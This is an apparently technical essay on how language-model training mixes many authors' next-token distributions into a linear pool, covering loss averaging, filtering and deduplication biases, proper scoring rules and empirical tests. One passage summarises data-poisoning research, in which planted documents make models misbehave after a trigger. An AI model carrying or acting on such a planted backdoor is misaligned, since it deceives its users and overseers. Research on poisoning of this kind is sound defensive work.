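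Developers can also change the weights through the way they average the loss. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model for text and images, gives a formula that covers several choices at once. If example $k$ has $n_k$ tokens and its token losses are $\ell_{k,t}$, the total loss is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_k\frac{n_k^{\alpha}}{\sum_m n_m^{\alpha}}\cdot\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{t=1}^{n_k}\ell_{k,t}$$

With $\alpha=1$ every token counts equally. With $\alpha=0$ every example counts equally, so each token's loss is in effect divided by the length of its document. Youtu-VL 2.0 uses $\alpha=1$ for most of its training. In the final stage, where contexts are up to 256,000 tokens long, it uses $\alpha=1/2$ to stop very long examples from dominating. That stage covers 350 billion of the 15.2 trillion training tokens.

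Treating each of A's and B's documents as one example gives these weights:

| Averaging rule | B's share of the total loss weight | B's weight at a document's first token |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per token ($\alpha=1$) | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Square-root compromise ($\alpha=1/2$) | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Equal weight per document ($\alpha=0$) | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Dividing each token's loss by its document's length raises B's overall share from one half to the document share of 10/11. But at the first token, B already had a weight of 10/11 because B wrote more documents. Each of B's first tokens now counts ten times as much as each of A's, which raises that weight to 100/101. A developer who wants whole texts to follow document shares should therefore leave the token losses undivided.

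The same choice comes up in later stages of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example with one sequence of 5 tokens and another of 10. Averaging within each sequence first gives each token in the shorter sequence twice the influence of a token in the longer one.

### How data curation resets the weights

*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) points out that multiplying token losses by weights can be understood as a form of data curation. Doubling the loss on a token has the same effect on the optimum as including that token twice. The equivalence also works in the other direction, so filtering and repetition amount to setting weights. If document $k$ has $n_k$ tokens and appears $m_k$ times in the final training data, author $i$'s token share is

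$$s_i=\frac{\sum_{k\text{ by }i} m_k\,n_k}{\sum_{k} m_k\,n_k}$$

Here $m_k$ is zero for a document that a filter removes and seven for one that the developers repeat seven times. The pool contains only authors whose documents are in this final data, and their shares may be very different from their shares of the web.

Of the steps in preparing training data, filtering usually removes the most documents. The Olmo 3 developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered out spam, adult content, non-English text and documents of unsuitable length or format, which left 38.8 billion. A page that was filtered out adds nothing to its author's weight in any context.

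The developers then removed duplicates. Exact copies made up 67% of the remaining documents. After also removing near-copies and repeated passages, they had 9.7 billion documents, about 4% of the original number. If 2,000 websites had copied someone's article, it would have given its author 2,000 times as much weight before this step as after it. In *K2-V2* (2025), the developers treat copying as an indirect sign of quality, so they include documents with two to five duplicates three times, rising to ten times for those with over 1,000. The same article would count ten times under their procedure. Voting theory also addresses whether copies should count at all.

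Olmo 3 reintroduces repetition based on a quality score. The developers trained a classifier to tell ordinary web text from examples they considered good, which were mostly chatbot conversations and simple explanations from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. In one example they give, they drop the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and include the top 5% seven times. An author whose text all falls in that top group has seven times as many tokens in the training data as in the candidate pool. The weight an author gains or loses at this step depends mostly on how closely their style resembles the good examples.

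Finally, developers decide how much to take from each source. The Olmo 3 team trained many small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on a set of benchmarks. Code rose from 1.5% of tokens in the candidate pool to 6.9% in the mixture, while general web pages fell from 87% to 76%. As a result, each token of code in the pool got more than five times the weight of each token of a web page. Choosing the mixture for its effect on benchmark scores therefore also changed the weight of everyone who wrote those sources.

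Published methods for choosing each source's proportion, such as DoReMi, DoGE and DML, can give very different answers for the same corpus. Belenki and colleagues compare several mixtures of SlimPajama, which has seven sources. The last column gives the perplexity on Wikipedia text of a billion-parameter model trained on each mixture. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

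| How the mixture was chosen | Wikipedia's weight | Common Crawl's weight | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| DML | 0.016 | 0.125 | 13.02 |
| In proportion to size | 0.040 | 0.520 | 10.67 |
| Equal weights | 0.143 | 0.143 | 8.89 |
| DoGE | 0.148 | 0.197 | 8.70 |
| DoReMi | 0.244 | 0.378 | 8.09 |

Wikipedia's weight varies by a factor of nearly 16. As expected, the models predict Wikipedia text better as its weight rises, although the other weights change too. How closely the formula predicts real models' behaviour is a separate empirical question.

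The difference matters more in some contexts than in others. In a context that occurs five times as often per token in Wikipedia as in the other sources combined, Wikipedia's authors would have about 7% of the weight under DML's mixture and about 62% under DoReMi's.

The range also depends on what the developers want to optimise. When Belenki and colleagues minimised the average loss over all seven sources, one of their methods gave Wikipedia a weight of 0.216. When they aimed for a low loss on question-answering tasks instead, the computed weight was zero, which they raised to 0.0014 by adding a small amount of every source.

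Developers may also replace an author's wording while keeping the content. For Youtu-VL 2.0, developers had a model rewrite web pages that had failed quality filtering, often in the voice of a randomly chosen persona. This produced 500 billion tokens, or 3.7% of the text available for training. The next-token distribution in these documents is mainly the rewriting model's, so that model becomes an author with a larger share than most people could ever have. The original writers still influence what the text is about.

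These calculations treat the training data as a single collection, but developers usually train in stages. Olmo 3, for example, follows its main stage with 100 billion tokens of selected data, more than half of them synthetic. Adding up shares across both stages would probably understate the later stage's influence, because the last updates move the network towards the most recent mixture.

### Whose text filters keep

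There is evidence that filters don't remove text at random, so they can change authors' expected shares, which random removal would leave unchanged. Most of this evidence concerns types of language or subject matter rather than individual authors, because researchers seldom know who wrote a web page.

Gururangan has some of the most direct evidence about authors. He scored articles from US school newspapers with a version of the quality filter for GPT-3 (2020). The filter gave higher scores to articles from schools in areas with higher home values and more educated residents, but it gave similar scores to news outlets with high and low factual reliability. So it shifted weight towards students from wealthier areas without shifting it towards more accurate journalism. The filter is old, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still cites this pattern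 as a concern for filters that use Wikipedia and similar pages as models of good text.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, studied African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They ran 16 automated filters on equal numbers of web documents in this variety and in the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the African American Language documents. In most of the training corpora they examined, 0.007% to 0.18% of documents were in African American Language. In one corpus of text selected as educational, the share was 0.0009%.

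Document length may explain part of the difference between the two groups. The African American Language documents in the comparison were about a third shorter on average, and *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers' scores can reflect length as well as quality. The effect on authors would be just as large either way, because a filter that removes short documents reduces the weight of people who write briefly.

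The document counts may even overstate the weight that speakers of African American Language get. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers to judge texts from C4, a widely used web corpus. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were probably not by native speakers. Many of these looked machine-generated, and others came from companies imitating the style on social media.

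Filtering can also change an author's distribution. C4 excludes any page that contains a word on a fixed list. Deas and colleagues found that this made every grammatical feature they measured less frequent, but by different amounts. Sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", were the most common feature before filtering but not after. If a filter removes documents because of the words that follow a context, the surviving text no longer represents how its authors continue that context. The optimal model then pools these altered distributions, so adjusting the authors' weights alone could not undo the filter's effect.

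In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied how four filters treat Common Crawl sentences that mention different groups of people. They analysed only the sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Among these, a list of sexual vocabulary flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged 3.5% and 5.7%, respectively. Two annotators read a sample of the flagged sentences and would have kept 88.5% of it.

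These percentages are for sentences that had already triggered a filter, so they do not show how much of all text about transgender people developers remove. They also do not show who wrote the sentences. Filtering by mentions still affects context weights, because if a filter removes many of the sentences that mention a group, whoever wrote the remaining sentences has all the weight when a user asks about that group.

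### Small shares and rare contexts

A local historian who is the only person to write about a village may have a tiny token share and still have nearly all the weight in contexts about the village. If no other author ever writes the context $x$, every other term in the denominator is zero, so the historian's weight is one, however small their token share is.

The averaging result limits how common such contexts can be. Author $i$'s weights average to $s_i$, so that author can have at least half the weight at no more than a fraction $2s_i$ of training positions. For someone who wrote one token in a million, that is at most two positions in a million. The limit applies to training text, but a user can enter a rare context at any time.

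Attackers can exploit this through data poisoning, planting documents that teach a model to misbehave after a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger training sets offer protection. About the same number of planted documents worked on models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted documents made up less than a thousandth of a percent of the largest models' training tokens.

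Context weights explain why the percentage matters so little. Adding clean text lowers the attacker's token share, but not their weight after the trigger, unless some of the new text also contains the trigger. The formula does not explain why the attack needs a particular number of documents, since one would be enough at the exact optimum. Souly and colleagues suggest that a network needs a certain number of successive updates on the planted text to learn the behaviour. They also found that further training on clean text alone gradually weakened one of their attacks. That text held no new information about what should follow the trigger, so the weakening must have come from how the network learns and forgets, which the formula leaves out.

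## Which training objectives could produce a different pool

Many losses without a logarithm have exactly the same optimum as cross-entropy, the linear pool, even though the proof for cross-entropy used an inequality about logarithms. To get a different pool, developers would have to either use information about which author wrote each text or accept a model whose predictions differ from its authors' even when they all agree.

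### Scores with the same optimum

A *scoring rule* assigns a number to a forecast after the outcome occurs. It is *strictly proper* if the expected score is best only when the forecast equals the true distribution. Cross-entropy training uses the logarithmic score, $\log Q(y)$, which is strictly proper by Gibbs' inequality. The Brier score, which is based on squared errors, is also strictly proper. As a loss for the token $y$ that came next, it is

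$$\sum_z\big(\mathbf 1[z=y]-Q(z)\big)^2=1-2Q(y)+\sum_z Q(z)^2$$

where $\mathbf 1[z=y]$ is 1 for that token and 0 for every other. Averaging over the tokens that each author writes, and then over the authors, gives

$$L_{\text{Brier}}(Q)=1-2\sum_y\bar P(y)Q(y)+\sum_yQ(y)^2=1-\sum_y\bar P(y)^2+\sum_y\big(Q(y)-\bar P(y)\big)^2$$

Only the last sum depends on the model, and it is zero only when $Q=\bar P$. The optimum is the linear pool again.

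The same argument works for any strictly proper score $S$. The expected score on text by many authors is $\sum_i w_i\sum_y P_i(y)\,S(Q,y)=\sum_y\bar P(y)\,S(Q,y)$. This is also the expected score on text by a single imaginary author whose distribution is the pool $\bar P$, so the best forecast is the pool by the definition of strict propriety.

The next table shows how much worse several predictions score than the linear pool when A and B have equal weight. The spherical score, another strictly proper rule, divides the predicted probability of the token that came next by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities.

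| Prediction for fair, unfair, expected | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool (0.41, 0.41, 0.18) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never "expected" (0.50, 0.50, 0) | infinite | 0.049 | 0.027 |
| All equally likely (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| Logarithmic pool (0.29, 0.29, 0.42) | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.071 |
| Author A (0.80, 0.02, 0.18) | 0.964 | 0.304 | 0.158 |

All three scores rank the same prediction first, but they order the rest differently. A model that gives zero probability to "expected" has an infinite cross-entropy, yet it ranks second under the spherical score. If a network cannot output the pool exactly, the choice of score can therefore affect which approximation is best.

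The choice of score also seems to affect how well training goes. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) tested the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores on translation and summarisation models. The Brier and spherical scores need the probability of every possible outcome, which is infeasible for whole texts, so the scores were applied to one token at a time. Models trained from scratch learned fastest and did best with the logarithmic score, but switching to one of the other scores for the last part of training usually helped. When LLaMA-7B was fine-tuned to follow instructions, replacing the logarithmic score with the Brier score raised its English-to-German result on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 25.4 to 29.2.

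All three scores have the same optimum, so these gains can't come from a different target. Shao and colleagues suggest that training with each score takes a different path towards that optimum. In one experiment, fine-tuning with the Brier or spherical score improved both of those scores but made the logarithmic score much worse, which could not happen if the model were already at the shared optimum.

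### Bregman divergences

A more general theorem explains why the average keeps appearing. Take any strictly convex function $\phi$ of a probability distribution. The *Bregman divergence* it generates is

$$d_\phi(P,Q)=\phi(P)-\phi(Q)-\langle\nabla\phi(Q),\,P-Q\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. Geometrically, it is the height of $\phi$ at $P$ above the plane that touches $\phi$ at $Q$. If $\phi$ is the sum of squared probabilities, $d_\phi$ is squared distance. If $\phi$ is $\sum_yP(y)\log P(y)$, it is KL divergence.

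Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering with Bregman Divergences*, proved that the point with the lowest average divergence from a set of points is their mean, whichever Bregman divergence is used. For authors, the key step of their proof is

$$\sum_iw_i\,d_\phi(P_i,Q)=\sum_iw_i\,d_\phi(P_i,\bar P)+d_\phi(\bar P,Q)$$

The last term is zero only when $Q=\bar P$. The equation generalises the compensation identity from the cross-entropy proof. The term that training cannot remove again measures disagreement. For squared distance, it is the variance of the authors' distributions, which is 0.304 for A and B.

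Banerjee and colleagues call the result somewhat surprising because a Bregman divergence need not be convex in its second argument, so the average loss may not be convex either, yet it still has a single minimiser. They also report a converse, that if the mean always minimises the average of a smooth loss of this kind, the loss must be a Bregman divergence.

The theorems about scores and divergences are closely related. For any strictly proper score, let $\phi(P)$ be the expected score of someone who believes $P$ and reports it. If the score is continuous, the expected loss from reporting $Q$ when the truth is $P$ is exactly $d_\phi(P,Q)$. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) uses this fact but reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict the results above.

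### Why the logarithmic score can also give a logarithmic pool

Neyman and Roughgarden assign a different pooling rule to each proper scoring rule. Given experts' forecasts $P_i$, their *quasi-arithmetic pool* is the distribution $P^*$ that satisfies

$$\nabla\phi(P^*)=\sum_iw_i\nabla\phi(P_i)$$

For the quadratic (Brier) score, $\nabla\phi(P)$ is $2P$, so $P^*$ is the ordinary average. For the logarithmic score, $\nabla\phi(P)$ is $\log P$ plus a constant, so averaging the logarithms and rescaling gives the logarithmic pool. Neyman and Roughgarden's method therefore differs from language model training, which gives the linear pool with the same score.

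The order of the arguments explains this. They prove that the quasi-arithmetic pool minimises $\sum_iw_i\,d_\phi(Q,P_i)$, where $Q$ is the pooled forecast, whereas training minimises $\sum_iw_i\,d_\phi(P_i,Q)$. The first argument is the truth and the second is the forecast, so their pool is the distribution that, if true, would make the experts least wrong on average. In language model training, the authors' distributions are the truth, since they produced the text, and the model is the forecast. Squared distance is symmetric, so the quadratic score gives the linear pool either way.

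For the two columnists, the orders compare as follows:

| Pool | Average $\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\Vert\,Q)$ | Average $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P_i)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.474 | 0.964 |
| Logarithmic | 0.602 | 0.837 |

Neyman and Roughgarden also justify quasi-arithmetic pooling by the profit it guarantees. Suppose a forecaster who is paid by the logarithmic score asks A and B for their forecasts, and pays each of them half of what the score would award for their forecast. If the forecaster submits the logarithmic pool, the profit is 0.837 whichever word comes next. With the linear pool, it is 1.176 if the word is "fair" or "unfair" and zero if it is "expected". The logarithmic pool guarantees the highest profit, and they prove that the quasi-arithmetic pool does so in general.

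If the words come from A's and B's actual writing, however, "fair" or "unfair" appears 82% of the time. The linear pool's average profit is then 0.82 × 1.176, or 0.964, which beats the logarithmic pool's 0.837 by 0.127, exactly the logarithmic pool's extra cross-entropy. The logarithmic pool is better for a forecaster who wants to guard against the worst outcome. Maximum-likelihood training optimizes the average over the authors' text, so it produces the linear pool.

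Neyman and Roughgarden's forecaster also has each expert's full distribution, whereas ordinary training data contain only single tokens, usually with no record of who wrote them.

### What unlabelled text leaves out

Without this information, no loss can produce the logarithmic pool. As the cross-entropy proof showed, two columnists, C and D, who both continue "The ruling was" with probabilities (0.41, 0.41, 0.18) would affect the model exactly as A and B do. The same is true for any loss computed only from single continuations without authors' names, because the two pairs' words have the same distribution.

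The two pairs have different logarithmic pools. C and D agree, so theirs is (0.41, 0.41, 0.18), while A and B's is (0.29, 0.29, 0.42). A training procedure that receives only these words must treat the two pairs alike, so it cannot return the logarithmic pool for both. If a loss returned (0.29, 0.29, 0.42) for A and B, it would return the same answer for C and D, who both use "expected" only 18% of the time.

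The argument extends to every pooling rule. Anything that training learns from unlabelled continuations of one context must be some function $h(\bar P)$ of the mixture. Suppose the pool must be $R$ whenever all authors hold the same distribution $R$. The mixture is then also $R$, so $h(R)=R$. Since this holds for every $R$, $h$ leaves every mixture unchanged, and the rule is the linear pool. The result requires no assumption about the loss.

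Longer texts weaken this conclusion because they can contain evidence about who is writing. Suppose each document has two sentences that begin "The ruling was", and its author chooses the two continuations independently. Both continuations are "fair" in 32% of A and B's documents, since (0.80² + 0.02²)/2 is 0.320, and in 17% of C and D's, since 0.41² is 0.168. "Fair" followed by "unfair" appears in 1.6% of A and B's documents and 17% of C and D's.

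A learner given the number of authors, two, and their equal weights could recover both distributions from these pairs. The pair "fair, fair" has probability 0.320, which is 0.152 more than the 0.168 that independence predicts. The square root of 0.152 is 0.39, so the authors' probabilities for "fair" are 0.41 + 0.39 = 0.80 and 0.41 − 0.39 = 0.02. The learner could then compute the logarithmic pool. This would be far harder with millions of authors and contexts that almost never recur.

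Next-token training doesn't do this anyway, because with a strictly proper score, the optimum after any longer context is still a linear pool. Evidence about authorship changes the weights, as when the word "fair" raised A's weight to 0.976.

### Comparing the model with each author

If developers had an estimate of each author's full distribution, perhaps from a separate model of each author, they could use objectives that produce other pools. One family comes from the *alpha-divergences*, which include both directions of KL divergence as limiting cases. For $r$ between 0 and 1, they can be written

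$$D_r(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1-\sum_yP(y)^rQ(y)^{1-r}}{r(1-r)}$$

Minimising the weighted average of $D_r(P_i\,\|\,Q)$ means maximising $\sum_y\big(\sum_iw_iP_i(y)^r\big)Q(y)^{1-r}$. With the constraint that $Q$ sums to one, the solution is

$$Q(y)\propto\Big(\sum_iw_iP_i(y)^r\Big)^{1/r}$$

This is a rescaled *power mean* of order $r$. As $r$ approaches 1, the divergence becomes $\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,Q)$ and the result is the linear pool. As $r$ approaches 0, the divergence becomes $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_i)$ and the result is the logarithmic pool. Razafindralambo and colleagues study power means of every order and credit the general optimality result to Amari. Orders below 0 emphasise the author who gives a token the lowest probability, and orders above 1 emphasise the author who gives it the highest.

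| Order $r$ | fair | unfair | expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 0 (logarithmic pool) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 1 (linear pool) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that, for orders $r$ from 0 to 1 and equal weights, the pool's logarithmic loss is never higher than its members' average loss, whichever outcome occurs. This holds because the power mean is at least the geometric mean when $r\ge0$, and the power means sum to at most one before rescaling when $r\le1$, so rescaling never lowers them.

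They show that for every order outside this range, some pair of distributions breaks the guarantee. Negative orders break it where members disagree, as when the pool of order −2 gives "fair" 0.120, below A's and B's geometric average of 0.126. Orders above 1 break it where members agree. Both columnists give "expected" 0.18, but the pool of order 2 gives it 0.14 because rescaling takes probability away from the word they agree on.

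"Safe" here means no worse than the average member, which is a weaker requirement than being best. The researchers also pooled sets of ten neural networks trained on the same classification task. The best order was around 0.3 to 0.5 for images of skin lesions, 0.6 to 1 for film reviews and about 1.4 for everyday images. The linear pool is guaranteed to be best for cross-entropy when its members generate the data, as authors do. These results don't contradict that, because the networks did not generate the correct labels in these tests.

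*Total variation* gives a rule more like a median. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If A wrote three quarters of the sentences, A's distribution, (0.80, 0.02, 0.18), would have the smallest average distance from the authors. The linear pool would still give "unfair" a probability of 0.215 because of B. With equal weights, A's distribution, B's and their linear pool all have an average distance of 0.39, so there is no unique answer.

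With more authors, the medians for separate tokens need not sum to one. Adding a third author with equal weight and probabilities (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) gives medians of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.18, which sum to 0.38. Because the pooled probabilities must sum to one, the optimum moves above the medians. Median rules also have strategic advantages, which economists have studied in voting.

### Losses that change the mixture

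Even without labels, a loss can change the result if it does not preserve unanimity. A mild example is label smoothing, which developers use to discourage overconfidence. It trains the model towards $(1-\epsilon)\bar P+\epsilon/m$ instead of $\bar P$, where $m$ is the vocabulary size and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.1. This is equivalent to adding an imaginary author with weight $\epsilon$ who chooses tokens uniformly at random.

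Most other alternatives make the model sharper than the mixture. One way to get such a loss is to apply the alpha-divergence to the sampled tokens, treating each as a distribution with all its probability on one token. The average loss is then lowest when $\sum_y\bar P(y)Q(y)^{1-r}$ is highest, which gives

$$Q(y)\propto\bar P(y)^{1/r}$$

The power now applies to the mixture, not to each author. With $r=0.5$, A and B's mixture and C and D's mixture both become (0.46, 0.46, 0.09). As $r$ approaches 0, the loss approaches $-Q(y)$ up to constants, and a model that minimises it puts all its probability on the most likely token. Total variation has the same problem when applied to single tokens, because it equals $1-Q(y)$.

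Shao and colleagues cite a theorem that the logarithmic score is the only proper score, apart from rescaling and adding constants, that depends solely on the probability of the token that came next. Any other loss that depends only on that probability has the wrong optimum for at least some mixtures.

Some researchers use such losses for fine-tuning. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study $-Q(y)$ and the more extreme $-Q(y)^{10}$. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply each token's logarithmic loss by the model's current probability for that token and hold this multiplier fixed when they compute the gradient. Since $Q(y)\,\nabla\log Q(y)=\nabla Q(y)$, each step is the same as a step on the loss $-Q(y)$.

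Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on worked solutions. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with cross-entropy and to 31.6% with their method. On a set of factual questions, though, cross-entropy raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while their method lowered it to 30.1%. They explain that their method reinforces the model's existing predictions, which hurts when the model needs to learn something new. Their method also left more tokens with very high or very low probabilities than cross-entropy did.

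The mathematics result is a good reason to use the loss for problems with one right answer, where losing the less common continuations may do little harm. When authors hold different views, the same loss would favour the most common continuation, so if A wrote 51% of the sentences, the optimal model would always write "fair".

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MIXCE*, propose a compromise. Their objective mixes ordinary cross-entropy with *reverse cross-entropy*, which measures how unlikely the model's own outputs are under the data distribution. For one context, the loss is

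$$-\eta\sum_y\bar P(y)\log Q(y)-(1-\eta)\sum_yQ(y)\log\bar P(y)$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. The second term alone is lowest when the model always writes the likeliest token. With $\eta=0.5$, the minimiser for A and B is about (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). Developers do not know $\bar P$, so Zhang, Wu and colleagues approximate the second term by rewarding $Q(y)$ on training tokens. This version gives about (0.42, 0.42, 0.15), a smaller change.

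Reverse KL divergence from the model to the mixture, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\bar P)$, is also zero only at the linear pool. MIXCE has a different optimum because it leaves out the term in this divergence that favors variety in the model's output. Reversing the divergence gives the logarithmic pool only when the model is compared with each author separately.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues want to correct trained networks' tendency to give too much probability to text that no person would write. Because of this tendency, a loss whose optimum is sharper than the mixture could bring a real network closer to the mixture. They tested this on artificial data from a known distribution over 1,000 words, where each word depended only on the one before. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the trained model and the true distribution was 0.0810 with cross-entropy, 0.0794 with the approximate MIXCE loss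 and 0.0744 with the exact one. A mixture of the two KL divergences, which has the correct optimum, gave 0.0750.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2 models on real text. People who compared samples from the largest model preferred MIXCE to cross-entropy by 135 judgments to 85 on Wikipedia text and by 139 to 79 on web text, with the rest undecided. They showed little preference on stories. MIXCE's advantage on automatic measures mostly disappeared when the researchers sampled only from each model's most likely tokens and tuned the cutoff. Much of the problem they were correcting therefore seems to lie in the unlikely tokens.

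## How closely trained networks match the average

The proof identifies the prediction with the lowest expected loss, but a trained network may make a different one. Researchers have compared the two using substitutes for authors, such as websites, artificial sources and invented biographies.

### Averaging the predictions of separate models

In one of the most direct tests, Belenki and colleagues trained a separate model on each of SlimPajama's seven domains, which include Wikipedia, books and GitHub. To predict the loss of a model trained on a mixture of these domains, they averaged the seven models' probabilities for each token, weighting each model by its domain's share of the mixture, and computed the loss of that average. They compared these predictions with the losses of real models trained on the mixtures. Every model had 280 million parameters and trained for 10,000 steps, or about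 5 billion tokens.

Over 20 mixtures, the averaged probabilities ranked the losses on each domain with a Spearman correlation of 0.951, where 1 means a perfect ranking. A cruder method, which averages each model's mean probability over a whole validation set instead of working token by token, reached 0.898. Averaging the models' parameters gave −0.139, no better than a random order. The linear pool averages outputs, so the theory gives no reason to expect averaging parameters to work.

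In a separate test, they predicted the average loss for 48 other mixtures. The constant guess in the table is the mean loss of the mixtures they used for fitting.

| Prediction method | Squared error, 7 domains | Rank correlation | Squared error, 18 domains | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 0.0115 | none | 0.0125 | none |
| Averaged probabilities | 0.0281 | 0.912 | 0.0039 | 0.886 |
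| Linear regression on mixture proportions | 0.0164 | 0.234 | 0.0066 | 0.646 |
| The same regression plus the averages' losses | 0.0005 | 0.976 | 0.0005 | 0.953 |

The averaged probabilities put the mixtures in nearly the right order but get the level of the loss wrong. On the seven SlimPajama domains, their squared error is more than twice that of the constant guess. They do better on the larger set, which adds eleven question-answering datasets. A linear regression that uses the averages' losses removes almost all of the error, so most of it must be systematic.

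A good ranking is only limited evidence for pooling. More Wikipedia text in training usually lowers the loss on Wikipedia, so many formulas can get the order right. Two existing regression methods that don't average probabilities had rank correlations of 0.920 and 0.923 on the seven domains, although they needed 25 trained models while averaging needs only seven.

Domains also differ from authors, because a model trained on a single domain such as Wikipedia already merges a huge number of writers. This test does not show how it merges them.

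### Fixed weights in place of context weights

Belenki and colleagues gave each domain the same weight in every context, but the optimal weights depend on the preceding text. An optimal model gives a text $z$ the probability $\sum_j d_jP_j(z)$, which is at least $d_iP_i(z)$ for any source $i$. If source $i$ wrote the text, the model's total extra loss on it, compared with a model of that source alone, is therefore at most $\ln(1/d_i)$. For a source with 4% of the documents, this is 3.2 nats, or about 0.003 nats per token in a text of 1,000 tokens. If an average gives that source a fixed weight of 4%, its extra loss can be up to 3.2 nats on every token, because the weight doesn't adjust to the text.

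Fixed weights should thus make the predicted losses too high, but the extra training data behind each single-domain model lowers them. The Wikipedia model trained on 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, while a model trained on a mixture with 4% Wikipedia trained on only 200 million. The average therefore combines models that each predict their domain better than a model trained on the mixture could.

### Comparing a model with counts

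The result can be tested on recurring contexts without knowing who wrote them, because the pool's probability for a token is the fraction of times that token follows the context. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, ran this test on Pythia, a family of models with public training data, at sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Izzo counted which tokens followed each of about 84,000 contexts in the training text and measured the total variation distance between those frequencies and the models' predictions.

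The match was almost perfect for a fifth of the contexts, with a distance of at most 0.0056. Agreement generally improved with model size and more training. Izzo chose the contexts to cover many lengths and frequencies, so the one-fifth figure does not apply to ordinary text. In a random sample, about 99% of contexts would have occurred only once.

Most of the best matches were boilerplate that only one token ever follows. Some of the worst were contexts that occur more than 10,000 times with many different continuations. For example, the start of a line of Java code that declares a private text variable occurs 14,151 times, and the 12-billion-parameter model's prediction for what follows is a distance of 0.79 from the real frequencies. Among such frequent contexts, the model's match was worse when the continuations were more varied, with a correlation of 0.81. In all four examples that Izzo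 lists, the model's probabilities were more spread out than the real frequencies.

This is a problem for the pooling account because authors who disagree produce varied continuations, so the match seems to be worst where the choice of pooling rule matters most. But these contexts are also short, and short contexts contribute little to the training loss because they occur only at the start of each 2,048-token window. Among frequent contexts with varied continuations, longer ones matched better, with a correlation of −0.70 between length and distance. Users' prompts are usually longer than a few tokens, so the fit in ordinary use may be better than in these examples.

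Chance differences between training runs explain little of the gap between large models and the frequencies. Izzo compared models of the same size that were trained on the same text, but in a different order and from different starting parameters. At 70 million parameters, two of these models differed more from each other than from the frequencies. At the two largest sizes in this comparison, the models were closer to each other than to the frequencies, so they shared most of their departure from the frequencies.

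### Rare authors

Many of the largest distances Izzo measured came from contexts that occur only once or twice in the training data. A model that exactly minimized the training loss would reproduce whatever followed those contexts, but the 12-billion-parameter model gave those tokens almost no probability. This mismatch is probably an advantage, because the model relies on similar text by other people instead of on one or two occurrences.

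*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) shows how this depends on the number of sources. Its experiments trained transformers on between 1 and 65,536 different linear regression tasks and estimated which tasks each network's predictions implicitly assumed. With few training tasks, the assumed tasks were the ones in the training data. As the number grew, the assumed tasks became more like the whole population that the training tasks came from.

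If authors behave like these tasks, a network trained on a few prolific authors will reproduce those authors, while one trained on millions will predict an unfamiliar writer as if they were a typical member of the population. The local historian who has all the weight in contexts about one village would have less influence in practice, because the network would base part of its prediction on what others write about villages.

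### The softmax bottleneck

The *softmax bottleneck* is a rank limit on the distributions that the last layer can produce. The matrix of logits for $C$ contexts and $V$ tokens is the product of a $C\times D$ matrix and a $D\times V$ matrix, where $D$ is the number of entries in the vector that summarises the context, so its rank is at most $D$. Taking the logarithm of the softmax subtracts a constant from each row, so the log-probabilities have rank at most $D+1$. If the logarithms of the pooled probabilities have a higher rank, the model cannot match the pool in every context.

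As in the example of "king" and "woman", pooling can itself cause the problem. Suppose $D=1$, and the numbers for "fair", "unfair" and "expected" are 1, −1 and 0. If the context's number is 2, the output is (0.87, 0.02, 0.12), much like columnist A. If it is −2, the output is (0.02, 0.87, 0.12), much like B. The equal-weight pool of these outputs is (0.44, 0.44, 0.12), which the layer cannot produce, because its probabilities always satisfy

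$$Q(\text{fair})\,Q(\text{unfair})=Q(\text{expected})^2$$

So a layer that can represent each author exactly may be unable to represent their average. *onóna* (2026), a paper on models with two tables of token vectors, gives a similar counterexample. An equal-weight average of two softmax outputs has log-probabilities of rank 3, while a single softmax layer of the same size can reach only rank 2.

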